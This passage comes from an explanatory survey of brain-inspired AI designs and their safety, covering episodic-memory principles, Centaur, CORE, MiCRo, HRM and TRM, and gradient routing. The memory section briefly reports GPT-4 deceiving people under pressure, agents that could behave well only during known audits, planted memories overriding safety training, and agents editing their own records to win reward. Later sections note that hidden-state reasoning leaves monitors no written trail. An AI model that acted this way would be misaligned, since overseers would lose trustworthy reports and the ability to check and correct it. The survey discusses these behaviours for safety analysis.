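DeChant sees this control over an agent's history as one of four possible benefits. Memory could also help people monitor an agent that works where nobody can watch it. It could provide evidence that the agent has kept to agreed limits, for example that a company has not used a civilian system for military purposes. And it could help explain an action, since people need an accurate account of what an agent did before they can explain why it did it.

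The same record could make an agent more dangerous, because a long deception requires remembering both what one did and what one told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad held notes from a single session, so this is only indirect evidence about episodic memory. DeChant also worries that an agent could remember when safety audits take place and what they contain, and behave well only during them.

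Privacy is a more immediate concern. Even if a robot works correctly, one member of a household could use its memories to spy on another, a manufacturer could collect them for profit, and a government could search them for signs of dissent.

Memories may also affect behaviour in unplanned ways. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door. When it later has to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. An attacker could also plant memories. Language models learn from examples in their prompts, and several hundred harmful examples can overcome a model's safety training. DeChant suggests that a set of recalled episodes could do the same, whether assembled by an attacker or by accident. He offers this as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that compare agents with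 and without memory.

He proposes four principles for a safer design. None of the three systems was built to satisfy them, but their designs suggest how well each would meet them.

| Principle | HippoRAG | EM-LLM | Titans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | Yes, they are text | Partly, since each set of vectors belongs to a known stretch of text | No |
| Users can add and delete memories | Yes | Partly, since later vectors may keep traces | They can add text but cannot delete one episode |
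| Users can detach memories from the rest of the system | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | Only the whole memory at once |
| The agent cannot edit its memories | Only if the operator blocks write access | Yes, the program leaves saved events unchanged | No, each new input can alter old memories |

The last principle is to protect the record from the agent. If an agent's reward depends on a report that it writes from memory, changing the memory may be easier than doing the work. Many language agents break this rule because they write and revise their own notes. An operator could have a separate program record each event as it happens and give the agent read-only access. The program could still make errors while recording, so the operator would also need to keep the original source with each entry.

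DeChant also suggests limiting which new memories may influence actions, summarising only potentially dangerous events, and adding examples of bad behaviour as warnings. Deleting sensitive episodes protects privacy but removes evidence an investigator might need. He does not say who should decide when privacy and investigation conflict.

His principles also conflict with Rao and colleagues' plan. Offline replay would turn episodes into changes in the model's weights, so deleting the original record would no longer delete what the model had learned from it. A designer who wants both his principles and offline replay would have to decide before each replay which memories the model may keep permanently.

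## The argument for scaling up cognitive architectures, 2019 to 2026

Developers improved language models largely by training bigger transformers on more text, but nobody has scaled up cognitive architectures in the same way. Mineault and colleagues argue for doing so, because they expect the result to be safer as well as more capable. Their plan combines three linked foundation models (large models trained on broad data and used for many purposes), huge records of human behavior, and a programming language for describing how people think. This differs from building a larger ACT-R with more hand-written rules. In 2024 they judged the plan "within reach of today's technology".

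### One decision in three models

A psychology experiment can show what each model would do. People choose between two products after seeing what several experts recommend, and they know how often each expert is right. In a simplified version, three experts are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The most accurate expert recommends product A, and the other two recommend product B.

| Foundation model | Input | Output | In the example |
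|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A description of the task, perhaps with a person's earlier choices | A prediction of what people will do | 60% of people choose A |
| Cognitive | The task and people's choices, real or simulated | The source code of a probabilistic program | A program that states what people assume about the experts |
| Inference | The program's assumptions, the data and a limit on time or computation | The conclusion that someone with that limit would reach | A is 90% likely to be better after one expert, and B is 51% likely after all three |

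The 60% is made up, but the other figures follow from the experts' reliability.

A probabilistic program makes random choices, and people can run it forwards to generate data or backwards to explain it. Here it might toss a coin to decide which product is better, then have each expert name that product with a probability of 90%, 80% or 70%. Out of 10,000 forward runs, about 550 would produce the recommendations above, with B the better product in 280 of them and A in 270. Running the program backwards amounts to keeping only those 550 runs, which gives B a 51% chance of being better. This takes far too much computation for realistic problems, so the inference model would learn to produce a good approximation directly.

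Many people would not bother with the full calculation, and the theory of resource rationality explains why that can be sensible. It assumes that an intelligent system picks the way of thinking with the highest value of

expected value of the decision − cost of the thinking

Someone who always followed the best of the three experts would be right 90% of the time, and combining all three perfectly would raise that to 90.2%. If a correct choice is worth a dollar and each recommendation takes a cent's worth of effort to consider, following one expert earns 89 cents per choice on average and combining all three earns 87.2. The theory's weakness is that the one-cent figure is an assumption. If considering a recommendation took less than a tenth of a cent's worth of effort, combining all three would earn more, so a researcher who is free to choose the figure can make a great deal of behaviour look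 rational. Mineault and colleagues suggest measuring effort through response times, eye movements and the time that chess players spend on a move.

The models would also help train one another. The behavioural model would supply simulated participants, so researchers could test an idea without running a new experiment each time. The cognitive model would turn the simulated participants' choices into programs, and the inference model would train on those programs.

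The safety benefit depends mostly on the cognitive model, because people can read its output. But the proposed language would let a program call a large language model as a single step. People could easily read a line such as "ask the language model whether this is dangerous", but they would learn almost nothing from it about where the answer comes from.

People's choices also do not show which program they are using. Someone who picks A may always follow the best expert, or may add up all three recommendations while treating the 70% expert as only 60% reliable. With these three experts, both programs give the same answer to every question. They could give different answers if the experts changed, and unfamiliar conditions are where a safety engineer most needs to know which one the person is using.

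The plan would be expensive. Besides psychology tasks, Mineault and colleagues want data from video games, animal experiments, websites such as GitHub, and virtual reality systems that track people's eyes and bodies as they walk around. They compare the work of building the language to building PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. The plan needs the data, the training and the language all to succeed. Mineault and colleagues find it reassuring that the technical risks are mostly independent, but if each part had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 34%.

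### Centaur and the prediction of choices

The closest match to the behavioural model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Mineault and colleagues cited an early version of this work, a project on 160 psychology tasks, and Marcelo Mattar contributed to both papers. Centaur's purpose was psychological, and Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the goal was to "understand the human mind as a whole".

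The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and which key they pressed. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. It covers slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests and many other tasks, including the one with the experts. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They ignored its errors on the rest of the text so that it would learn to predict people's choices rather than reproduce the instructions.

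They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. A grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights has 64 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter changes what the grid does by adding the product of two thin grids, 8,000 by 8 and 8 by 8,000, which together have only 128,000 numbers. Across the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's size, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

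The researchers trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They also tested on three kinds of experiment that were not in the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to what people chose.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the additions | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
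| A familiar game with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64%, and a score of 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. This is a solid improvement, but Centaur still fails to predict much of what people did.

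In these tests Centaur could see a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Binz and colleagues also made it play on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In a game with two slot machines it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and it tried the less familiar machine to learn more about it roughly as often as people did. In another study, Centaur had to predict the behaviour of other players. Like the human participants, it predicted people well (64% correct) and artificial agents badly (35%).

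### Prediction without a mechanism

Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that it was never given severe tests, which it would probably fail if it did not work like a person. They also say that it lacks the most basic limits of human thought and behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes a task or gives absurd instructions. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

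Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make the point by comparing Centaur with ACT-R and Soar. In ACT-R, a memory that nobody uses becomes harder to retrieve, so the theory rules out a person whose unused memories become easier to retrieve over time. Centaur does not rule out such a person, and could probably learn to predict one if the data contained an example. It also does not specify how long any mental step takes, and it stops learning once training ends. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. One of them, Christian Lebiere, helped to develop ACT-R, so they have a stake in the comparison, but their argument does not depend on ACT-R being correct.

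In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur needs a description of the task, using the four tasks on which it did best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J", Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the participant's sequence of key presses, it still beat them on two. Centaur always did better with the original text, so it does use the instructions, but much of its success comes from patterns in the choices, such as participants' tendency to repeat their last one.

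The "J" test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. Centaur predicts what a participant will press next, and the participants had never seen the false instruction. Anyone who watched a person ignore an instruction 20 times would expect them to ignore it again. The test with only the key presses is stronger evidence, because a model of how people weigh expert advice should need the advice as input.

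*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur as a substitute for human participants, comparing its predictions and generated behaviour with those of other models. It concluded that Centaur was not yet ready for that role.

These objections matter for safety because the roadmap relies on training to instil human-like assumptions. A network that matches people's choices by using their tendency to repeat earlier choices may have learned few of those assumptions.

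### From predictions to explanations

Binz and colleagues gave a partial answer in the original paper, where they presented Centaur as a step towards a theory and showed how to use it to find one. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the published version made weaker claims than the first draft.

The demonstration used participants' choices from the task with the experts. The researchers gave these choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain them. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises both bad predictions and extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer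 positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it, like someone who picks A in the example above. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and the new model was simple enough to read.

This is close to what the cognitive foundation model would do, except that people did the last step by hand. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of the process. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote theories of how people choose, and Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each experiment. The theories were also tested in ten experiments with real people, and the paper reports that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. The human test is essential because the theories might otherwise describe only how Centaur behaves.

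Two of Centaur's creators have since built a model whose mechanism they chose in advance. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, describe Centaur as a black box and introduce CORE, a stack of simple memories that reads the text of an experiment as speech sounds and predicts the next key press. Each memory is a grid of numbers H. For an input x with key k, it changes as follows:

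v = x − αHk

H ← αH + βvkᵀ

αHk is what the memory already predicts for this key after some forgetting, so v is the prediction error. The memory stores only this error. The forgetting factor α and learning rate β depend on the input. The rule closely resembles the one in Titans, the language model with a memory that learns during use, although Binz and Schulz built theirs from established principles of psychology.

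CORE was fitted to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. On participants left out of the fitting, its total prediction error was about 20% lower than that of a transformer with a matched configuration, and it predicted better in all 62 studies. Its error was about a third lower than Centaur's, and it predicted better in 47 of the 62 studies, with roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. The comparison with the matched transformer is more informative here because it comes closer to isolating the effect of CORE's structure.

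CORE can also generate choices of its own, and when Binz and Schulz used it to simulate the original experiments, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. A version with a single memory layer reproduced 22, and one without forgetting reproduced 42. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. It also failed to reproduce an experiment in which people learned two rules better when they practised one at a time. Ordinary neural networks tend to need interleaved practice instead, and a brain-like model ought to capture this difference.

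CORE's mechanism can be partly interpreted. In one part of the model, memories faded much faster whenever a new game began, much as people are thought to clear their picture of one event when the next one starts. Binz and Schulz picked out the part where this effect was strongest, but on average it appeared in 94 of the 128 parts of that layer. But CORE only predicts key presses, and it does not plan, pursue goals or contain modules with separate jobs. It is therefore a test of the value of psychological structure, but not of the safety claims.

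### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The main argument against all such structure comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claimed that general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods based on human knowledge, and by a large margin. Chess programs won through massive search rather than grandmasters' concepts. Speech recognition improved when statistics replaced rules about words and the vocal tract. The same happened in Go and computer vision. In each case, Sutton argued, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but later held back progress.

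Cognitive architectures seem like an obvious target. No amount of extra computation would have taught the hand-written ACT-R adding program to multiply.

Defenders can reply that choosing a structure is different from writing down knowledge. Sutton himself wanted researchers to build in methods that can discover things, and he noted that successful vision networks still used convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. A designer who uses convolution assumes that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears, but the network learns what edges are. Attention is also a chosen structure. CORE's forgetting memory and the shared workspace of Goyal and colleagues count as structure rather than written-down knowledge too, since training fills in their contents.

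The three-model plan would learn human assumptions from data, but Mineault and colleagues also want to give the programming language a standard library of human biases from psychology, which is much closer to what Sutton warned against.

The reply shows only that a structured system could scale, and an early lead is weak evidence that it will. Suppose a structured system starts with an error rate of 10% and cuts it by a tenth each time its developers use ten times as much computation. A general system starts at 20% and cuts its rate by three tenths with each such increase. After two increases the structured system still has the lower error rate (8.1% against 9.8%), but after three it has the higher one (7.3% against 6.9%). Defenders therefore need to compare how quickly the two kinds of system improve, which nobody can do for the three-model plan until someone builds it.

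Work on predicting human behaviour gives each side some support. CORE's success suggests that the right structure helps when there are only a few million examples to learn from. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that model size does not limit predictions on experiments like those in Psych-101, but larger models transfer better to experiments outside it. General knowledge from a huge amount of text, which CORE lacks, seems to help with that transfer. Performance on unfamiliar experiments matters more for robustness.

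### ARC and the shrinking human advantage

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, the puzzles that Mineault and colleagues cited as a task where people far outperform AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The first grid in a pair might contain a hollow shape, and the second the same shape filled in. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help. A computer receives the same grids as tables of whole numbers, so its results can be compared fairly directly with people's.

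In 2024 one could reasonably say that language models could not match people on these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified a score of 97.5% on the original set for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

The foundation had already released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

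These results badly weaken the premise that ARC marks a lasting human advantage. General-purpose models closed most of the gap, as Sutton would have predicted, and on ARC-AGI-3 they did so within six months. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparison with other models, and by that measure people still lead on ARC-AGI-3. But a research programme that would take years cannot safely depend on a gap that is closing this fast. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that design still has some value, because the same model gained 37 points when its inputs and memory were managed better. That improvement came from ordinary engineering that did not require inspiration from the brain.

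Two other arguments for cognitive architectures still hold. The first is data efficiency. A person can grasp a new puzzle after a childhood of experience, while a large language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A high score does not show how much experience the system needed, which is partly why researchers have tried small brain-inspired networks on ARC. The second is assurance. Even when a system scores 99.9%, its correct grids do not reveal how it found the rules or whether it would behave acceptably outside the test.

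### Flourish and the money for brain-inspired AI

The safety proposal came from a fairly small group of researchers. Four of the six contributors to the cognitive architectures chapter in Mineault and colleagues worked at one organisation, Basis. Investors have put much larger sums into brain-inspired AI for reasons other than safety.

Flourish, a start-up building brain-inspired AI models, has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which drew on a Wired report. Bezos contributed about a fifth, and the other investors included Alphabet's venture arm, GV. The company wants models that need far less power than today's language models. It points out that a single server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain.

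Flourish is also developing memory systems based on the hippocampus and has built models that learn continuously, according to Pulse 2.0's *Flourish*. The full research effort could take five to ten years. The 2026 roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* calls for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, and it too gives efficiency as a reason to learn from the brain.

Efficiency and safety are separate goals, and success at one could make the other harder. A system that uses a thirtieth of the energy lets its owner run 30 copies for the same electricity bill, even if no one can tell what the copies are doing. Continuous learning would save the cost of retraining, but engineers would have to keep testing the model or limit what it could learn between tests.

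## Brain-structured networks compared with ordinary ones, 2024 to 2026

The systems that advocates of brain-inspired AI often cite may perform well because they have more weights than their rivals, better training data or more computation, rather than because they copy some feature of the brain. Researchers can settle this with a matched comparison, in which they build a second network without the brain-like structure and keep everything else the same. Hardly any study matches everything, but even partial matches have changed the conclusions about some well-known designs.

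### Four experts modelled on brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) presents MiCRo, a language model whose parts imitate four networks in the human brain.

| Expert | Brain network | What the network does in people |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | Processes words and sentences, with little response to arithmetic or music |
| Logic | Multiple demand network | Supports attention and working memory, and works harder as tasks get harder |
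| Social | Theory of mind network | Reasons about what other people believe and intend |
| World | Default mode network | Recalls memories, imagines events and follows a story over many sentences |

Unlike the experts in most mixture-of-experts models, each expert in MiCRo is a copy of a whole layer, including attention, and the router sends each token to only one of the four. The copies come from an ordinary pretrained model with about a billion parameters, so they start out identical. Three stages of training then make them different:

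1. The researchers collected questions from 19 existing datasets and had OpenAI's o1 model write out step-by-step answers. Another model, GPT-4o, assigned every sentence of those answers to one of the four experts, and each expert trained on its own sentences. This set had only 3,055 examples.
2. The experts stayed fixed while the router learned from the same examples which expert to choose.
3. The whole model trained on 939,000 examples of instructions and answers, without any labels for the experts.

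The division of labour between modules mostly survived the third training stage, which could easily have erased the effects of the first. Mittal and colleagues found in 2022 that modular networks need extra pressure to specialise, and here a training set about 0.3% as large as the final one provided enough.

MiCRo's router sent mathematics mainly to the Logic expert and emotional texts to the Social expert. It split word problems between Logic and World, which makes sense because they also involve keeping track of people and objects. Removing the Logic expert substantially lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the Social expert raised them slightly. An operator can also remove experts to steer the model, for example to favour social over logical reasoning in a reply.

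The experts' functions were not cleanly separated, though. Removing the Language expert usually lowered scores to chance on every test, because the early layers relied on it for almost everything. Removing the World expert also lowered scores on the social questions in one broad test. AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried the method neuroscientists use to locate brain networks in a scanner, which compares responses to two kinds of material, such as sentences and strings of nonsense words. It identified the Language and Logic experts but not the Social one. The team suspects that its social reasoning test was too small, with only 10 pairs of items.

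### What the labels added

The study included two useful baselines. One was the ordinary model, trained on the same data without experts. The other had MiCRo's architecture and training stages, but in the first stage each sentence went to a randomly chosen expert. The table gives average scores on six tests, in percent.

| Starting model | No experts | Random experts | Brain-like experts | Brain-like, one irrelevant expert removed |
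|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.2 |

The comparison with random experts is better matched because both models have the same number of weights. The brain-like labels added 2.7 points with one base model and 1.1 with the other. Against the ordinary model, MiCRo gained only 0.5 and 1.0 points, although it stores four times as many weights in its layers. With Llama, MiCRo did worse than the ordinary model on four of the six tests, and its small lead came from one test of social reasoning and one of general knowledge. The last column slightly overstates MiCRo's performance because the researchers chose by intuition which expert to remove for each test.

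Neither baseline tests whether basing the categories on the brain helps. The random-label baseline shows that sorting the sentences is better than not sorting them, but sorting by school subject might have worked just as well. AlKhamissi and colleagues say their method would work with any meaningful division, such as technical fields or natural languages. To show that the brain-based categories matter, someone would have to train a comparison model with equally sensible categories that don't come from neuroscience.

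*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), a later version of the study, extended the experiments to a model with 3 billion parameters. It makes the slightly weaker claim that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models, and it reports that MiCRo behaves more like people on ten measures from classic psychology experiments. The experts made the model's structure partly readable without a clear loss of ability, which is a decent result for assurance even if the gain in scores is small.

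### Specialised neurons that nobody designed

Ordinary language models may already divide their work in a similar way. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and no brain-like parts, using 46 tasks that covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then estimated how much each neuron matters as

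importance ≈ (change in the neuron's activity between the prompts) × (effect of that activity on the model's preference for the right answer)

and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. The formula is only an approximation, so Han and colleagues also intervened directly. They replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the activity from the altered prompt, and measured the effect on every other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on the rest.

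The division among the three kinds of reasoning seems to come with the ability to do the tasks, rather than merely reflecting that social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. GPT-2, an old and much weaker model, represents such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning.

This weakens the argument for building brain-like modules to get specialisation, since large models develop some of it anyway. But the neurons specialised for different kinds of reasoning sit side by side in the same layers, with no limited interface between them, so they are not modules that an inspector could easily separate. Some groups of these neurons also account for only part of an ability. Disabling the top neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%, so most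 of the ability must lie in other neurons or be duplicated there.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a small network attracted enormous attention because of its supposed likeness to the brain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, mostly from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, described a network with 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solves puzzles without writing out any reasoning. It has two modules, a fast one for details and a slow one that is meant to plan. In simplified form:

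fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), once every few steps

In the published experiments, the fast module updates four times and the slow one twice in each pass. The network produces its answer from the slow module's state. It can then use both modules' states to start another pass, up to 16 passes in total. During training, it is corrected after every pass.

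Wang and colleagues compared this with the cortex, where higher areas combine information over longer periods than lower ones, and where slow rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles a second coexist with fast ones of 30 to 100. They also looked for a likeness in the trained network. The participation ratio measures how many independent directions a group of neurons uses:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activity in direction i. Equal variances of 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because one direction dominates. The slow module had a ratio of 90 and the fast one 30, a threefold difference. In the mouse cortex, higher areas exceed lower ones by a factor of about 2.25. Before training, the two modules had nearly equal ratios, so the difference was learned. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was correlational and did not show that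 the difference helped the network reason.

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC puzzles, after training on about 1,000 of them. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, with a limited budget for reasoning, scored 21.2%. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size got about half HRM's score. But HRM added both the two-speed hierarchy and a mechanism that decides when to stop making passes, so the comparison couldn't show which change had produced the improvement.

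### ARC Prize takes the model apart

The ARC Prize Foundation examined the model two months later. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. The first score is impressive for such a small network, and the foundation does not count the second as meaningful progress. Its researchers then changed one part at a time:

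- They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. Its score came within about 5 points of HRM's, without any tuning. HRM also uses more computation, which might explain some of the remaining gap.
- They varied the number of passes. A second pass added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- They trained with many passes but allowed only one at test time. This network still scored over 15 points higher than one trained on single passes, so repeated correction mattered mainly as a way to learn.
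- They left out the 560 training puzzles that were not part of the evaluation. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from training on the example grids of the very puzzles in the test.

The last result reflects an odd feature of HRM's design. When it answers a puzzle, HRM receives one grid and an identification number but not the puzzle's examples, so it must already have learned the rule for that number during training. This was not cheating, because the answers stayed hidden, but the network can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen. HRM therefore gives little support to the hope that brain-like designs cope better with unfamiliar problems.

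### A smaller network without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, went further and removed the hierarchy. Her paper *Less is More* (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers. TRM keeps a draft answer and a working state from one step to the next. It updates the working state six times, uses it to revise the draft once, and runs this cycle three times per pass.

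She could simplify the design because she noticed that HRM's slow state, which was supposed to do the planning, held the current answer. When converted back into symbols, the state was a nearly complete Sudoku grid.

| | Ordinary transformer | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Large mazes | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
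| Very hard Sudoku | 0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau used a version of TRM without attention to test the design choices separately. It had only 5 million parameters and solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles.

| Change to TRM | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the fast and slow updates | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
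| Seven stored states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One stored state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for learning | 56.5% |

The shortcut in the last row corrects only the final update of each module and treats everything earlier as fixed. It saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also recommended it because the brain probably cannot trace an error back through a long series of steps. The shortcut assumes that the states have settled by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they had not. Replacing it with full correction through the cycle accounts for most of the improvement over HRM. The brain analogy had therefore supported both the shortcut, which lowered the score by about 31 points, and the use of two separate networks, which lowered it by 5. Keeping two states did help, but for the ordinary reason that it is useful to store both the current answer and the working behind it.

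The original explanation could have misled a company that wanted to scale up a brain-inspired design. The company might have spent its money on more levels of hierarchy, and the results from the version with seven states suggest that this would have made things worse. An inspector looking for dangerous plans could also be misled, because they would naturally start with the module labelled as the planner and would find draft answers there.

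ARC Prize gave the TRM paper first place in its 2025 awards, but *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points to the released model's score. The model reached most of its accuracy at the first recursive step. It solved nothing when the puzzle identification number was blank or wrong, so, like HRM, it depends on having seen the puzzles in training.

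### Reasoning that leaves no written record

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers and thought the model seemed to explore, backtrack and refine. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) later examined the network's fixed points, states that further updates leave unchanged. A puzzle can have several, some corresponding to wrong answers, and HRM tends to stay at the first one it reaches, which is closer to guessing than to a search that checks its results.

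HRM and TRM are in one respect worse for assurance than a language model that writes out its reasoning. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning inside hidden states removes the most accessible audit trail. Researchers can still decode a draft answer at each step, but this shows what the state can represent, not how the network reached the answer. A monitor can at least read written reasoning, even when it is unfaithful. Giving a network brain-inspired structure therefore does not by itself make its reasoning readable.

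### Planning on a cognitive map

Wolfgang Maass and colleagues at Graz University of Technology, with partners in China and Italy, developed a planner whose structure is based on the hippocampus. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The preprint, *Neural sampling from cognitive maps supports goal-directed planning and imagination*, calls it the generative cognitive map learner. The planner is designed for the hard case of planning for goals it has never encountered.

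The planner relies on three mechanisms that the researchers attribute to the brain. A cognitive map represents relations between things, including abstract ones, as positions and directions. Random sampling produces varied ideas for the next step. Compositional coding divides information and plans into reusable parts. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers*, the system samples a possible step, uses the map to check whether it leads towards the goal and, if it does, takes it and chooses again from the new position.

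A two-dimensional map illustrates the check. Suppose the goal lies 3 units east and 1 unit north, in the direction (3, 1). A step east is (1, 0), and multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the goal direction and adding the products gives 3. A step south, (0, −1), gives −1. The planner would go east without working out the rest of the route. This saves computation, but a step in the right direction can still lead to a dead end, which is one reason to sample several possibilities.

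TU Graz's *Brain-inspired AI developed by Graz University of Technology is capable of flexible planning and problem-solving* (2026) claims that the model uses significantly less energy than deep neural networks or large language models. That may well be true, but a language model can also translate a contract or write a program, so the two systems do very different ranges of tasks. Comparing the planner with a standard route-finding program, and with a version of itself without one of the three mechanisms, would be more informative. In a TU Graz release, Maass says the work is at "a relatively early stage of development".

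A map might also help an operator inspect the system by showing which goal it is heading for before it gets there. This would be easy for a system moving through a building, but in an abstract task the operator would first have to interpret the learned vectors, as with other trained networks.

### Deleting a capability

Modules could offer a safety benefit that is hard to get any other way. If a dangerous ability were confined to one module, developers could delete that module and release the rest of the network. Someone with full access to the released weights could not switch the ability back on, though they might retrain it.

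MiCRo's experts are poorly suited to confining dangerous knowledge. Answering a question about making a virus more infectious takes language, logic and knowledge of the world, so the relevant abilities are spread across several experts, each of which also holds a great deal that is harmless. The final stage of training also let every expert learn from all the data. Two other methods are much better at confining knowledge to a particular set of weights, which can be any set the developers choose. Both are engineering methods rather than models of the brain.

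Training a network involves computing a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the data, with 1 letting a gradient through and 0 blocking it. Developers could therefore allow texts on virology to change only a reserved region of the network, then delete that region.

Suppose a network has two weights, r and f, and its developers will keep r and delete f. The network's output on a dangerous question is r + f, and the correct answer is 1.

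| Training on the dangerous question | r | f | Output after deleting f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, starting from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Masked, starting from zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked, but r already equals 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training spreads the knowledge over both weights, so deleting f removes only half of it. Masked training puts all of it in f. In the last row, the network already gives the correct answer when masked training begins, so there is no error to correct, f does not change, and deleting it has no effect.

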